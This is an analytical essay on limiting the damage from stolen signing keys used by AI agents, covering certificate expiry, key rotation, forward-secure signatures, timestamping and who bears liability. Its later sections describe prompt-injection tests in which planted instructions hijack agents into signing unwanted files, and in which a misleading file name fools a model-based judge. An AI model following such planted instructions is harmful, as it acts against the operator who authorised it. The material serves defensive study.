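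In this design, each certificate lasts only four days, but the key stays the same, and the server's software checks that each new certificate contains the same public key as the last. A website sends its certificate to every visitor, so a thief who has the secret key can download the latest one each day and keep impersonating the site. Four-day certificates therefore offer no protection against a theft that nobody notices. They do ensure that a revocation takes effect within four days and that the thief can't block it. An agent operator would get the same result by repeatedly extending the expiry date of one key, and would have to change the key itself to limit an unnoticed theft.

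#### The dispute since 2012

Certificate authorities and browser makers argued about short-lived certificates in the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for certificates. Kirk Hall of Trend Micro objected that a key might leak soon after the authority issued such a certificate. He argued that quick revocation would then protect the vast majority of users, because in most cases no attacker would be feeding them outdated answers about whether the certificate had been revoked. Langley (2012), in *Short Lived Certificates*, replied for Google, asking whether Hall meant an attacker who had the leaked key and was intercepting a user's connection.

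In *Short-lived certs*, a message to a Mozilla mailing list, Markham (2014) concluded that a three-day certificate with no revocation information carries a similar risk to a one-year certificate whose revocation checks return answers valid for three days. An attacker who captures a "good" answer can attach it to the one-year certificate, and revoking that certificate has no effect until the answer expires. Markham was writing about certificates issued by mistake, but the comparison also applies to stolen keys.

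Hall had in mind an unskilled thief, whom quick revocation stops, while Markham had in mind one skilled enough to get around it. Hall's argument looks stronger at first for agents' keys, because the verifier fetches the directory itself, so a thief who signs a web request normally has no old answer to attach. If operators had a fast way to notify verifiers, it would stop many skilled thieves as well.

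Short expiry, once a proposal, is now used in practice. Ristić, in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates*, recommends certificates that last up to seven days and contain no revocation information, arguing that longer ones keep the same key in use for longer and give an attacker more time to exploit it. Ma, in *Short-lived Certificates Reduce the Risk of Website Impersonation*, notes that keys often still work after their owners have given them up. Hancock (2025), who manages the automatic certificate renewal program Certbot at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also supports short-lived certificates in *Long Live Short-Lived Certificates!*.

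*Short-Lived Certificates Won't Fix Security* takes the opposite view, though its author's company makes certificate-management software and so has a commercial interest in the question. The post calls frequent renewal "a scary prospect" for the people who run IT systems, even though software can automate it.

#### Outages, clocks and the time that remains

Topalovic and colleagues address the risk of outages by having servers replace certificates well before they expire. If a server downloads a new four-day certificate every day, one failed download leaves about three days to repair the fault. An attacker trying to lock a site out by overloading the certificate authority would have to keep it overloaded for days. Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce this margin, and if certificates last only an hour, an hour-long fault is enough to leave a site without a valid one.

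Meunier and Major similarly advise operators to make the signed proofs that accompany keys on redistributed lists last much longer than the interval between editions of the list. If a proof expires before the next edition, everyone who uses the list stops recognising the operator at once.

Expiry depends on accurate clocks. A computer whose clock is a week fast will reject a valid four-day certificate, and one whose clock is a week slow will accept an expired key for another week, which gives a thief longer to use it. Topalovic and colleagues recommend that computers synchronise their clocks regularly. Regular synchronisation is enough for credentials that last days, but credentials that last minutes need clocks that agree much more closely.

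A stolen key always keeps working for some time after the authority stops issuing certificates. With daily renewal and four-day certificates, the newest certificate still has three to four days left at that point. Topalovic and colleagues consider this at least as good as OCSP, whose responses were also usually valid for a few days. The comparison is fair, but a thief can still do a lot with the key in three days.

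Reducing the remaining time to minutes would require an issuing service that is always online, and that service would be a target for attackers. The paper's alternative is to sign certificates in batches on an offline machine. An intruder who steals a batch gets certificates for future dates, which are dangerous if the intruder also has the website's secret key.

Topalovic and colleagues recommended combining short-lived certificates with the list of revoked certificates that Google sends to Chrome through software updates, because expiry doesn't help when someone steals a certificate authority's root key. To defeat that list, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the time of the revocation, which is harder than blocking one query. For agents, too, I think short expiry should accompany revocation, as a limit that still holds when notification fails.

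### Who may replace a key that the thief also holds

These limits hold only if the operator can replace the stolen key and the thief cannot. In some systems the current key authorises its own successor. WebOfTrust's glossary entry *pre rotation* warns that a thief who holds such a key can name a new one and shut the owner out.

Web Bot Auth avoids this problem because whoever controls the web address chooses the keys, and the signing key gives no control over the address. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes this kind of recovery as working by administrative fiat, and contrasts it with purely cryptographic systems, where the owner cannot regain control once a thief has captured the root keys. The operator can still lose control of the address through a directory takeover.

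#### The Update Framework

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, designed The Update Framework (TUF) for programs that download and install new versions of software. In the systems they examined, one stolen key could be enough to deliver malware to every user. TUF divides the authority of that key among four roles, each with its own keys:

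- The root role signs a file that names the keys of every role, including its own.
- The targets role signs the list of available updates.
- The release role signs a list of the current versions of the other files, so that users don't receive a mixture of old and new.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived file that identifies the latest release list.

An intruder who copies the timestamp key from a public server can sign files that present last week's release as the latest. This hides a newer security fix from anyone whose connection the intruder controls. Samuel and colleagues call this a freeze attack. The intruder still can't add malware, because that also requires the release and targets keys.

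On Thursday the project discovers the break-in. The holders of the root keys, who keep them offline, sign a new root file that lists a different timestamp key. Users' software stops trusting the stolen key as soon as it receives this file. The intruder can't sign a competing root file but can withhold the real one from users whose connections they control. That works only until one of the other files expires, because the intruder can't renew those.

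| Keys stolen | Can the thief deliver malware? | Can the thief hide new updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until another role's file expires |
| Release and targets | No | No |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Yes | Yes, until the root file expires |
| Root | Yes | Yes |

The most powerful roles can also require several signatures. If a role requires *t* out of *n* keys, a thief who has only *t* − 1 of them cannot use the role. Suppose, for illustration, that each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least two out of three is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance is this low only because the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on one computer, a single break-in takes them all, and Samuel and colleagues warn that small organisations with many keys tend to keep them all on one computer.

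TUF fails if a thief gets enough root keys to meet the threshold. The thief can then sign their own root file, and the project can't reliably replace the keys without another channel that users trust. Samuel and colleagues count it as equivalent to theft if the signing system will sign whatever an intruder submits, even if the intruder never copies a key.

Roles can also delegate part of their authority. In a prototype for PyPI, the public collection of Python libraries, each of more than 8,000 libraries had its own role, so a key stolen from one developer would endanger only that developer's library. *Diplomat* (2016) describes a later design built on delegation and estimates, from records of requests to PyPI, that the design could protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI for a month without anyone noticing.

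An agent operator could apply the same principle by keeping a root key offline and using it once a week to sign a list of the keys its agents may use. A thief who broke into the agents' servers could not extend that list. Web Bot Auth has no such layer, so verifiers would need an additional protocol to learn the root key and check the list.

#### Committing to the next key in advance

*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (Smith, 2019) introduced a system of the same name that relies on pre-rotation rather than on an administrator who could restore an owner's control. The owner commits to the next key before anyone can steal the current one. The commitment is a hash, a short value that anyone can compute from the next key but from which nobody can feasibly recover that key.

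With one key in use at a time, a theft would go as follows:

1. The operator creates key pairs 1 and 2. It publishes public key 1 and the hash of public key 2, and locks pair 2 away unused.
2. The operator's agents sign with key 1, and a thief copies it.
3. The operator discovers the theft and creates pair 3. It publishes a rotation statement that contains public key 2 and the hash of public key 3, and signs the statement with secret key 2.
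4. Each verifier hashes public key 2, compares the result with the hash from step 1, and checks the signature. If both match, it accepts key 2 and drops key 1.

The thief can sign requests with key 1 until step 4, but can't carry out step 3, because any replacement key has to match the published hash and the thief has neither half of pair 2. Pre-rotation protects the operator's control over its identity, but it doesn't help the operator notice the theft sooner or get the rotation statement to verifiers faster.

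The attacker's remaining target is the store that holds the next key. Version 1.1 of the KERI specification (Trust Over IP, 2026) notes that the owner can protect this store as heavily as necessary, because the next key isn't used to sign anything until the rotation. An operator that keeps both key pairs on the same server loses this advantage.

If a thief gets key 2 before the operator uses it, the thief can publish a rotation first. Verifiers treat the first version they see as authoritative, so the operator's own statement then looks like the forgery. According to Trust Over IP's security analysis, an ordinary identifier can't recover from this, but a delegated one can because a second party has to record each rotation in its own log before verifiers accept it. The two parties can later replace the thief's entry.

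Once the operator's rotation has reached verifiers, a thief who steals key 2 can no longer undo the rotation. But key 2 is now the everyday signing key, so the thief can sign requests with it until the next rotation. An operator that simply loses key 2 can't rotate at all. KERI allows thresholds and reserve keys for this reason.

### How the detection time changes the result

Suppose the operator detects a theft and removes the key *d* days after it happens. The thief's time then ends at the removal or at the scheduled replacement, whichever comes first. For a key that the operator replaces every *T* days and a thief steals at a random moment, the average time before cache life is

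*d* − *d*² ÷ (2*T*) if *d* is less than *T*, and *T* ÷ 2 otherwise.

| Time to detect and remove | Average use of a 30-day key | Average use of a 7-day key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.98 days | 0.93 days |
| 3 days | 2.9 days | 2.4 days |
| 10 days | 8.3 days | 3.5 days |
| Never | 15 days | 3.5 days |

Replacing a key weekly instead of monthly shortens the time a stolen key works by little more than an hour on average if the operator finds thefts within a day, and by 11.5 days if it never finds them. Whether frequent rotation is worth the risk of failed renewals therefore depends mostly on *d*, the time a theft goes unnoticed, and none of these designs supplies a value for it. Samuel and colleagues state that their work does not cover detecting a compromise. The 31-day maximum for a monthly key follows from the rotation schedule and the cache life, provided the thief can't get the next key,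 but estimating *d* requires records of real thefts.

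## Which signatures still count as the operator's after a theft

After a stolen key is revoked, people still have to decide what to do about the signatures they already hold. Websites hold logs of signed requests, merchants hold signed orders, and other companies hold signed agent cards. The thief may have made some of these signatures, and a forged signature passes the same check as a genuine one. With ordinary signatures, anyone who has the private key can forge past signatures as well as future ones, as *FROG* (2022) explains before proposing an alternative.

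A verifier can't use the date inside a signature to tell the operator's signatures from the thief's, because whoever signs also writes the date. A thief can sign a request on Friday and date it Tuesday.

Expiry catches many backdated requests when they first arrive. A request dated three days ago is still valid only if its lifetime exceeds three days, and the Web Bot Auth draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. Backdating does more harm later, when someone checks old records to decide, for instance, who must pay for an order.

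### A backdated ticket order

In an invented example, an operator's agent buys tickets from a merchant, who keeps each signed order as proof of the sale. The agent places an order on day 1. On day 3 a thief copies the signing key and sells the copy to the merchant. On day 5 the merchant forges an order for 200 tickets and dates it day 2, before the theft. The agent, still using the same key, places another genuine order on day 6. The operator discovers the theft and revokes the key on day 10. On day 12 the merchant forges another order, also dated day 2.

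The table shows which orders count as the operator's under three rules. The last column assumes that an independent service recorded each order on the day it was actually signed.

| Order | Really signed | Date inside | Reject everything | Accept dates before the revocation | Accept independent timestamps before the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Day 1 | Day 1 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
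| Forged | Day 5 | Day 2 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Genuine | Day 6 | Day 6 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Forged | Day 12 | Day 2 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

Rejecting every signature protects the operator from both forgeries, but an honest merchant would lose the proof of two real sales. *Forward-Secure Group Signatures from Lattices* (2018) describes the same difficulty for group signatures, which any member can make on the group's behalf. After a member's key leaks, people who accepted earlier signatures depend on the members to sign again with a new key, and some members would refuse.

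If a verifier accepts every order dated before the revocation, it will accept all four, including the one forged two days after the operator revoked the key. Using independent timestamps instead of the dates written in the orders would exclude that forgery, but not the one from day 5.

The third rule rejects both forgeries and keeps the order from day 1. But it also rejects the genuine order from day 6, and it requires the operator to know when the theft happened. Usually the operator knows only when it discovered the theft and has to work backwards. If it wrongly puts the theft on day 6, the rule accepts the forgery from day 5. If it picks too early a date, the rule rejects more genuine orders. Issuers of code-signing certificates, which computers use to check who published a program, have sometimes set this date wrongly.

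Independent timestamps also allow a check that works without knowing when the key was stolen. An honest agent's order would normally be timestamped within seconds of signing, whereas the day 5 forgery was timestamped three days after the date written in it. Rejecting orders with a large gap between the written date and the timestamp stops this kind of backdating, but a thief who writes the true date still passes until the key is revoked.

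### Keys that cannot sign for the past

Forward-secure signatures prevent backdating without an outside service. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proposed them at a conference in 1997. In *Two Remarks on Public Key Cryptology*, Anderson (2002) traces the idea to Adam Back's 1996 suggestion that the owner of an encryption key regularly compute the next secret and destroy the current one. Anderson wanted to stop a thief from forging messages under earlier keys, without making everyone track a long series of public keys.

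Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, gave a construction with a security proof. The public key stays fixed while the secret changes every period, for example every day. If *s*ᵢ is the secret for day *i*, the signer computes

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ᵢ)

and then erases *s*ᵢ. Each signature includes the number of its day, and the verifier checks it against the fixed public key and that number. The function *f* has to be easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.

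Squaring modulo the product of two large primes works as such a function. In a toy version with the product 77, suppose the secret on day 1 is 5. Squaring gives 25 for day 2. Squaring again gives 625, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, so 9 is the secret for day 3. The secret for day 4 is 81, or 4 after dividing. A thief who steals the 9 on day 3 can compute the 4 just as the operator does. To sign for day 2, the thief would have to recover the 25 by finding a square root of 9 modulo 77. That is easy with 77, but without the primes it is as hard as factoring the product, which is infeasible when the product is hundreds of digits long. Bellare and Miner's proof rests on this hardness. (It also treats a hash function as if its outputs were random, a common idealisation.)

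If the ticket-buying operator had used such a key, the merchant could not have forged either order dated day 2, but a forged order dated day 5 would still have passed. The operator's system needs the current secret to sign, so a thief who breaks in can take it and compute every later secret, because *f* is public. With daily periods, a thief who copies the secret at noon can also sign for that morning. *Strong Forward Security* objects that earlier forward-secure systems in general remain vulnerable from when a key is exposed until somebody detects the exposure.

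Anderson noted that, in stricter terminology, his mechanisms mainly offer "backward" security, since they protect what came before the theft. To protect what comes after it as well, he suggested keeping the material for later keys offline, at least for encryption. An operator could do the same for signing by generating a separate secret for each day on an offline machine and giving its server one at a time, so that a single break-in would yield only one day's secret.

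The Cardano blockchain uses forward-secure signatures for the computers that produce its blocks. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) calls this the most mature deployment in any blockchain. Cardano builds the changing key out of ordinary signing keys and changes it according to the chain's own count of time.

Operators using Web Bot Auth can get some of this protection without a new signature scheme. If an operator rotates its key and erases the old private key, someone who later steals the new key cannot sign with the old one. Anyone investigating an old request then needs the old public key and the dates when the operator used it. Operators remove expired keys from their directories, so a site that expects disputes should keep dated copies.

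Outsiders cannot check that an operator has erased its old secrets. One may remain in a forgotten backup, and a thief who finds the backup can sign for the days that secret covers.

### Independent timestamps

A timestamping service lets someone other than the merchant date a signed order. The merchant sends the service a hash of the signed order, so the service doesn't need to see the order itself. The hash would no longer match if anyone changed the order. The service adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result. The merchant can later use it to show that the signed order existed at that time.

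A timestamp shows only that a signature existed by a certain moment, not who made it. A thief can get a new forgery timestamped as easily as the operator can get a genuine signature timestamped, but can't get it backdated unless the timestamping service cheats or has lost control of its own key.

A site could also hash each hour's log of requests and have the service timestamp the hash. This takes 24 timestamps a day however many requests arrive, and the site can't add a forged request to an hour's log once it has been timestamped. It could still alter entries before the hour ends.

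*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for agents that trade financial assets. The design dates each action by when a blockchain network finalises it, regardless of the date the sender wrote. It also delays large actions. In the paper's example, a trade above $10,000 waits for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, while a revocation becomes final in about 20 blocks. An owner who revokes the agent's permission five blocks after the agent submits a $50,000 trade therefore stops the trade.

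By the same numbers, the owner has to send the revocation within 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. That helps against a stolen key if an alarm goes off at once, but the ticket operator took a week to notice.

### Single-use keys and public logs

Sigstore, a system for signing software, avoids keeping a signing key at all. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies it to agent cards. Red Hat's argument against long-lived keys is that a theft casts suspicion on everything the key ever signed. With Sigstore, a card gets its signature in four steps:

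1. The automated job that builds the agent proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a login token from GitHub, the service where the job runs.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that job for a few minutes.
3. The job signs the card, together with a record of the source code it came from.
4. A public transparency log called Rekor records the signature and the certificate, and the job discards the private key.

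The certificate has long expired by the time most people check the card, so they rely on the log to show that the job signed the card while the certificate was valid. Nobody can steal the key later and backdate a card, because no copy of the key remains.

Red Hat says signing cards with Sigstore leaves nothing to leak. That is true of old keys, but an attacker who takes over the build job can use its login token to obtain a fresh certificate and sign a malicious card in the operator's name. Red Hat's software also accepts cards without a Sigstore signature, even when set to enforce signatures, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. Until that changes, an attacker who can replace a card may be able to avoid the check by leaving the signature off.

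The log does help an operator find forgeries. A transparency log regularly publishes a hash of all its entries so far, and anyone who keeps that hash could notice if the log's owner later removed or altered an entry, because the hash would no longer match. An operator can therefore compare the entries under its name with its own list of signatures. If the log has 41 entries for a day on which the operator made 40 signatures, one entry needs explaining. The operator might find a theft this way within minutes. The theft can have happened no later than the date of the oldest unexplained entry, and the third rule in the ticket example depends on that date.

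Comparing the number of signatures in the log with the number on the operator's own list works only if verifiers refuse signatures that are missing from the log. Otherwise the thief can avoid detection by not submitting forgeries to it. The operator also has to keep its list where an intruder can't edit it. Even then, an intruder who makes the operator's signing system sign a forgery may also get it added to the list, so that the two counts agree.

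#### Why web requests seldom reach a log

An operator may sign a few agent cards a week, but its agents may send millions of requests. If every request were logged, ten million a day would mean about 116 log entries per second from one company. Each site would have to wait for the log entry before answering, and the public could see which sites the agents visited. Logging hashes instead of full requests would hide the pages but still show when the agents were active and how busy they were. In Red Hat's comparison of the two layers of its system, the build-time layer has Rekor as its audit trail and the layer that identifies running agents has none.

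An operator could log one hash per hour covering all the signatures it made in that hour, and later prove that a particular signature was in the batch. Proof that a signature is missing from the batch is less useful, because a dishonest operator could have left out a genuine one to disown it later. For an expensive order, a merchant could ask for proof that the order's signature is in the batch before delivering, and accept a delay of up to an hour.

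### What "incorruptible" proof leaves out

Writers often say that digital signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that signers cannot credibly deny what they signed. Ramil and colleagues write that any action an agent signs creates "an incorruptible proof", and that their record of who owns an agent gives "mathematical non-repudiation".

Under Ramil and colleagues' narrower theorem on impersonation, an attacker without the agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as the agent. The theorem follows from the standard assumption that nobody can forge signatures without the key, and it doesn't cover an attacker who has stolen the key. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that in traditional systems a stolen key is enough to authenticate.

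One proposal is to also monitor the agent's behaviour, including its response times, how often it refuses requests and the average size of its trades. In one example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, the system tolerates a deviation of 45 milliseconds, and a response time of 280 milliseconds raises an alarm. The monitoring was designed to detect when somebody has secretly replaced the agent's model, and its designers accept that it misses an attacker who stays within every tolerance.

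A thief with the key could easily make a large trade that barely changes the agent's monthly average. Suppose the agent made 1,000 trades averaging $5,000 in the past month, and the thief adds one at the agent's $50,000 limit. The average rises to about $5,045, so a check on the monthly average would miss the trade, though a check on each trade might catch it.

The ownership record is a signed statement that a certain person owns a certain agent. If it is genuine, the owner can't plausibly deny owning the agent. The record doesn't show whether the agent or a thief made a particular trade.

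Anderson observes that the usual legal definition of an electronic signature requires signers to keep the means of signing under their sole control. A thief who copies the key ends that control, but the key still produces mathematically valid signatures.

Operators can also choose whether their signatures remain proof permanently. *KeyForge* (2019) proposes email signatures that recipients can check on arrival but that anyone can forge later, so that a thief who steals an archive of emails can't prove they are real. Operators could do something similar by publishing each signing key after its last signature has expired. Sites could still recognise agents as they arrive, but old signatures would no longer be evidence. That might suit agents that only read pages, but it would be a poor choice for agents that spend money.

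### False claims of theft

A dishonest operator can exploit the same uncertainty. Suppose no theft took place, and on day 6 the agent bought 50 non-refundable tickets by mistake. On day 10 the operator announces that somebody stole its key on day 3. Under the third rule the order no longer counts as the operator's, and the merchant bears the loss. The operator could publish its own key to make the claim more convincing.

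*Forward-Secure Group Signatures from Lattices* lists as a benefit of forward security that members can't disown earlier signatures by exposing their keys, because signatures from earlier periods stay valid. Independent timestamps similarly protect signatures made before the claimed theft. But the operator chooses what date to claim, and neither method helps with signatures made after that date.

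Other evidence then has to show who placed the order. A genuine order usually leaves records on the operator's side of a user asking for the tickets, the agent opening a series of pages, the model producing the text that led to the order, and the signing system making the signature. A thief's order made elsewhere would leave none of these. But the operator controls the records and could delete them. They are stronger evidence if the operator had an outside service timestamp them every hour, before the operator had anything to hide.

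These records can also reveal that an agent was hijacked. If they show that the agent read a page with planted instructions and then placed the order, nobody stole the key, even if the operator would prefer to call it theft.

The merchant's server log shows the network address the order came from. An address belonging to the operator suggests that the order came from the operator's machines, though an intruder might have been using them. An unfamiliar address supports the claim of theft, but a dishonest operator could have sent the order from a rented machine. The company that rented out the machine may know who paid for it, and it has less reason to lie than the operator or the merchant.

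Behaviour is weaker evidence of who placed a single order. A site can compare the browser's characteristics, the pace of the clicks and the route through the pages with the agent's earlier visits. But a thief can run the same browser and copy the pace, and a genuine agent can behave differently after an update. Who received the tickets and whose account paid for them may be better evidence. If a thief only copies public pages, there is no recipient or payment to check.

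Sites and operators would need to agree in advance on which records to keep. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that need to be filled for controls of this kind to work.

### Who bears the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, attribution depends on who has the burden of proof. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a strict rule for a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Every action the company takes would have to carry its digital certificate. Whoever holds the company's main private key could make contracts and spend money in its name, and could issue narrower credentials to other AI systems. Courts would assign responsibility based on who holds the keys and on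 the chain of delegation.

The company could not defend itself by arguing that one of its AI systems exceeded its authority. If the system that checks credentials shows that the company acted, Arbel and colleagues write, "that is the end of the story". They expect this to make companies guard their keys carefully, but they also expect keys to be lost or stolen sometimes. In their example, an employee's laptop is stolen and the IT department revokes only that employee's access.

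Their strictest passages concern AI systems to which the keyholder itself gave permissions. If courts applied the same reasoning to an outside thief, a merchant would only have to produce a valid signature, and the operator would pay for the forged tickets as well as the genuine ones. That would make false claims of theft pointless and place the loss on the party best able to protect the key. The owners' personal losses would be limited, since Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability by default.

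On the other hand, Arbel and colleagues argue that making people pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. Some thefts fit that description, such as those that exploit a previously unknown flaw. A strict rule also gives merchants little reason to question a strange order, such as one for 200 tickets from an agent that has never bought more than two.

A court could instead presume that a valid signature is the operator's and let the operator rebut this with other evidence. In the ticket example, the operator could point out that nobody received the 200 tickets and that no independent record of the order exists from day 2. The presumption could end once the merchant learns of the theft, so that a merchant who keeps accepting the key does so at its own risk. Web Bot Auth makes it hard to establish when the merchant learned, because merchants aren't notified when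 a key is removed from the directory. A merchant with a day-old copy of the directory might still not know about the theft on day 11.

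## Prototypes and laboratory tests of narrower keys and faster revocation

The harm from a stolen key depends on its scope and on how long it works. Suppose an operator runs 10 agents that share one key, and each agent uses the same 200 sites. Whoever steals the key can pose as any of the agents at any of the sites, a total of 2,000 agent-site pairs.

| Arrangement | Keys to manage | Pairs one stolen key exposes |
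|---|---|---|
| One key for everything | 1 | 2,000 |
| One key per agent | 10 | 200 |
| One key per site, shared by the agents | 200 | 10 |
| One credential per agent and site | 2,000 | 1 |

In every row the two numbers multiply to 2,000, so narrow keys don't help if one break-in takes all of them.

The exposure from a stolen key can be measured by multiplying the number of pairs it covers by the hours it works. In the earlier example, a stolen shared key covers 2,000 pairs for up to 98 hours, or 196,000 pair-hours. Cutting the cache life from a day to five minutes reduces this to about 148,000, and giving each agent its own key instead reduces it to 19,600. This measure treats all pairs as equally valuable, but a thief who wants tickets from one seller needs only one pair.

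### Ten keys at one address

These figures assume that each site checks which agent and which site a key is for. But a verifier that follows Web Bot Auth accepts any current key in the operator's directory and attributes the request to the directory's address. If a thief scrapes a site with the seventh agent's key, the site attributes the scraping to the operator, and blocking the directory's address shuts out all ten agents.

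Separate keys at one address still make recovery easier. The operator can remove the seventh agent's key while the other nine agents keep signing, and a site that logs key identifiers can tell the operator which key the thief used. To limit the blame to one agent as well, the operator has to give each agent its own directory on its own subdomain, as Singh recommends for the customers of a shared host. Sites can then block one agent and keep admitting the rest, but they have to recognise ten names instead of one.

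Verifiers also have to enforce a key's scope, which Microsoft's systems failed to do in the Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023. A service that issues its own credentials can set their scope. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a test that Darktrace, a security company, reported in November 2026. In the test, a standard API key for Anthropic's Claude platform reached a storage service that could not be reached with credentials issued through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

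### Revoking one agent among many

*Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which several attacking agents and one legitimate agent sent requests to a gateway, a server that checks requests before passing them on. The researchers had planted a bait credential, and the gateway revoked any agent that used it. Because each agent had its own identity, the gateway could cut off some agents without disturbing the others.

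In one run, the gateway revoked three agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. It then refused their next 58 requests while other agents kept their access. No data left the system, but the defense wasn't the only reason, because all 90 attempts to export data went to an address that didn't exist.

In another run, the gateway revoked the legitimate agent because it used a bait key it had found instead of the correct key in its instructions. An operator that automatically revokes any agent that uses a bait key will therefore sometimes cut off its own agents. Giving each agent a separate identity limits each mistaken revocation to one agent.

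Decoy credentials help detect an intruder sooner only if the intruder goes looking for credentials, because a thief who already has a working signing key has no reason to touch a decoy.

### Keys that stay in hardware

A hardware keystore is a device, such as a security chip, a smart card or a hardware security module, that signs without releasing the key. An intruder can't take the key, so after the break-in ends they keep only the signatures they have already collected.

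In the 98-hour example, the stolen key could keep working for up to a day after the operator acts at hour 74. If signatures lasted 60 seconds, the intruder's last one would expire about a minute after that action.

A hijacked agent can still ask the device to sign, because asking for signatures is part of its job. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) describe a prototype they built to deal with this. They assume an attacker can plant instructions in what the agent reads or in the descriptions of the tools it uses. They exclude attackers who control the operating system's kernel or physically attack the device.

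#### Checking what the agent wants signed

The agent in the prototype never contacts the keystore directly. It sends its request to a separate program, which decides whether to pass it on. Suppose the operator wants the agent to sign a particular contract:

1. Before the agent reads anything, the operator's software registers a hash of the contract with the program.
2. The agent reads an email that contains a planted instruction to sign a different file.
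3. The agent follows the instruction and asks for a signature on that file.
4. The program hashes the file, finds that the hash doesn't match, and refuses.

The program only compares the file with what the operator approved, so it doesn't need to judge the agent's reasons. The agent cannot change the registered hash because it cannot call the tool that registers hashes.

Sambrook and Sovio tested three language models on 12 attack scenarios, running each scenario four times per model. In nine scenarios, the attacker tried to get an unwanted file signed. With the keystore in place but the program's checks switched off, these attacks succeeded in 18 of 108 trials. In the other three, the attacker asked the agent to reveal a secret key kept in an ordinary file instead of a keystore, and succeeded in 8 of 36 trials. In total, 26 of the 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded. With the full system, none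 of the 144 attacks succeeded.

The 18 successes in the first group show that a keystore alone doesn't stop a hijacked agent. The agent never revealed the key in the protected system, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the attack told it to open a key file that didn't exist there. The main tests also ran on a software imitation of a keystore, which has no resistance to physical tampering. Sambrook and Sovio checked separately that their software worked with a real security chip but didn't rerun the attacks on it.

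#### When nobody can approve the content in advance

An operator can't register a hash if the agent has to write the document itself, or if its task is to sign whatever needs signing in an inbox. In these cases, the prototype asks a person for approval. In trials of such tasks with the checks off, planted instructions succeeded 87% of the time with one model and every time with another. They never succeeded when the approval rule was on.

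No person took part in those trials. Each approval request timed out, and the program treated the timeout as a refusal. In the test of legitimate work, the software approved the request automatically. The trials show that nothing gets signed without an approval, but not whether a busy employee would spot a bad request among good ones. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that frequent requests can wear people down until they approve without looking, and their prototype does not limit how many it sends.

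They also tried using a second language model to judge whether each request matched the user's instructions. When the user had named a contract and the attacker substituted a file called "appendix_b.txt", this judge blocked all 60 attempts. When they renamed the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge blocked none of 60 attempts, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without it. An operator could use such a judge to send fewer questions to a person, but not to replace that person.

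#### Limits on the signer

Signing web requests differs from signing one known contract, because an agent that browses doesn't know in advance which pages it will request. An operator can still limit what the signing system will do for it:

| Limit on the signer | What it stops | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed sites and actions | Signing for anything outside the list | Misuse a site on the list |
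| Quota | Large numbers of signatures | Do harm with the first few |
| Human approval | Signing a listed action without a person's consent | Ask a careless person |

The prototype enforces a list of allowed tools and a quota of 15 signatures per five-minute session. In a direct test, it refused all 20 attempts to exceed a quota. But the forged order for 200 tickets in the earlier example needs only one signature, so a ticket agent would also need a limit on order size. An operator could let the agent buy up to two tickets on its own and require approval for more.

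These limits hold only if the agent has no other way to reach the key. Sambrook and Sovio's software also lets ordinary programming tools use the keystore directly, without the checks. They warn that people's tools and agents must never share a key, since an agent that can run commands might otherwise use those tools to bypass the checks.

The security chip is also slow for signing web requests. It took about 341 milliseconds per signature, compared with about one millisecond for the software imitation. The operator in the earlier example, whose agents send about 116 requests a second, would need roughly 40 such chips. When 20 agents used one chip at once, 67 of 100 requests failed because their sessions expired while they waited. Sambrook and Sovio intend the system for rare, valuable signatures, not for signing every request. A faster hardware module might cope, but they did not test one.

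An operator could sign orders and payments with a key held in hardware, and sign ordinary page requests with a software key at a different address. A thief who copied the software key could read pages under the operator's name but could not buy anything, provided that merchants refused orders signed with that key.

### A separate key for each agent and service

The narrowest arrangement in the first table is a credential for one agent at one site. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how this might work, but Ganesan has not built it, so the claims below are design claims.

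Ganesan starts from passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key pair for each website. A person's phone or computer holds the secret half and uses it after the person unlocks the device. Agents can't use passkeys on their own, because every use needs a person. In Ganesan's design, a program separate from the agent holds the keys in secure hardware, one for each agent and service.

The person responsible for the agent signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent is allowed, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent requests an action, the program checks the mandate before signing. It takes the service's address from the live connection, so a hijacked agent can't obtain a signature for one service by claiming to be talking to another.

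If an action needs approval, the program sends a summary to the person's phone. The approval covers a hash of that exact action, so an attacker can't reuse an approval for two tickets to buy 200. The service checks both the approval and the agent's signature.

#### A counter that can reveal a copied key

The design also includes a possible way to detect theft. Each signature carries a number that must be higher than the last one the service received from that key. Suppose an agent's last signature at a shop was number 41, and a thief has copied the agent's key. The thief signs number 42, and the shop accepts it. The real agent later signs its own number 42. Because the number hasn't gone up, the shop revokes the key.

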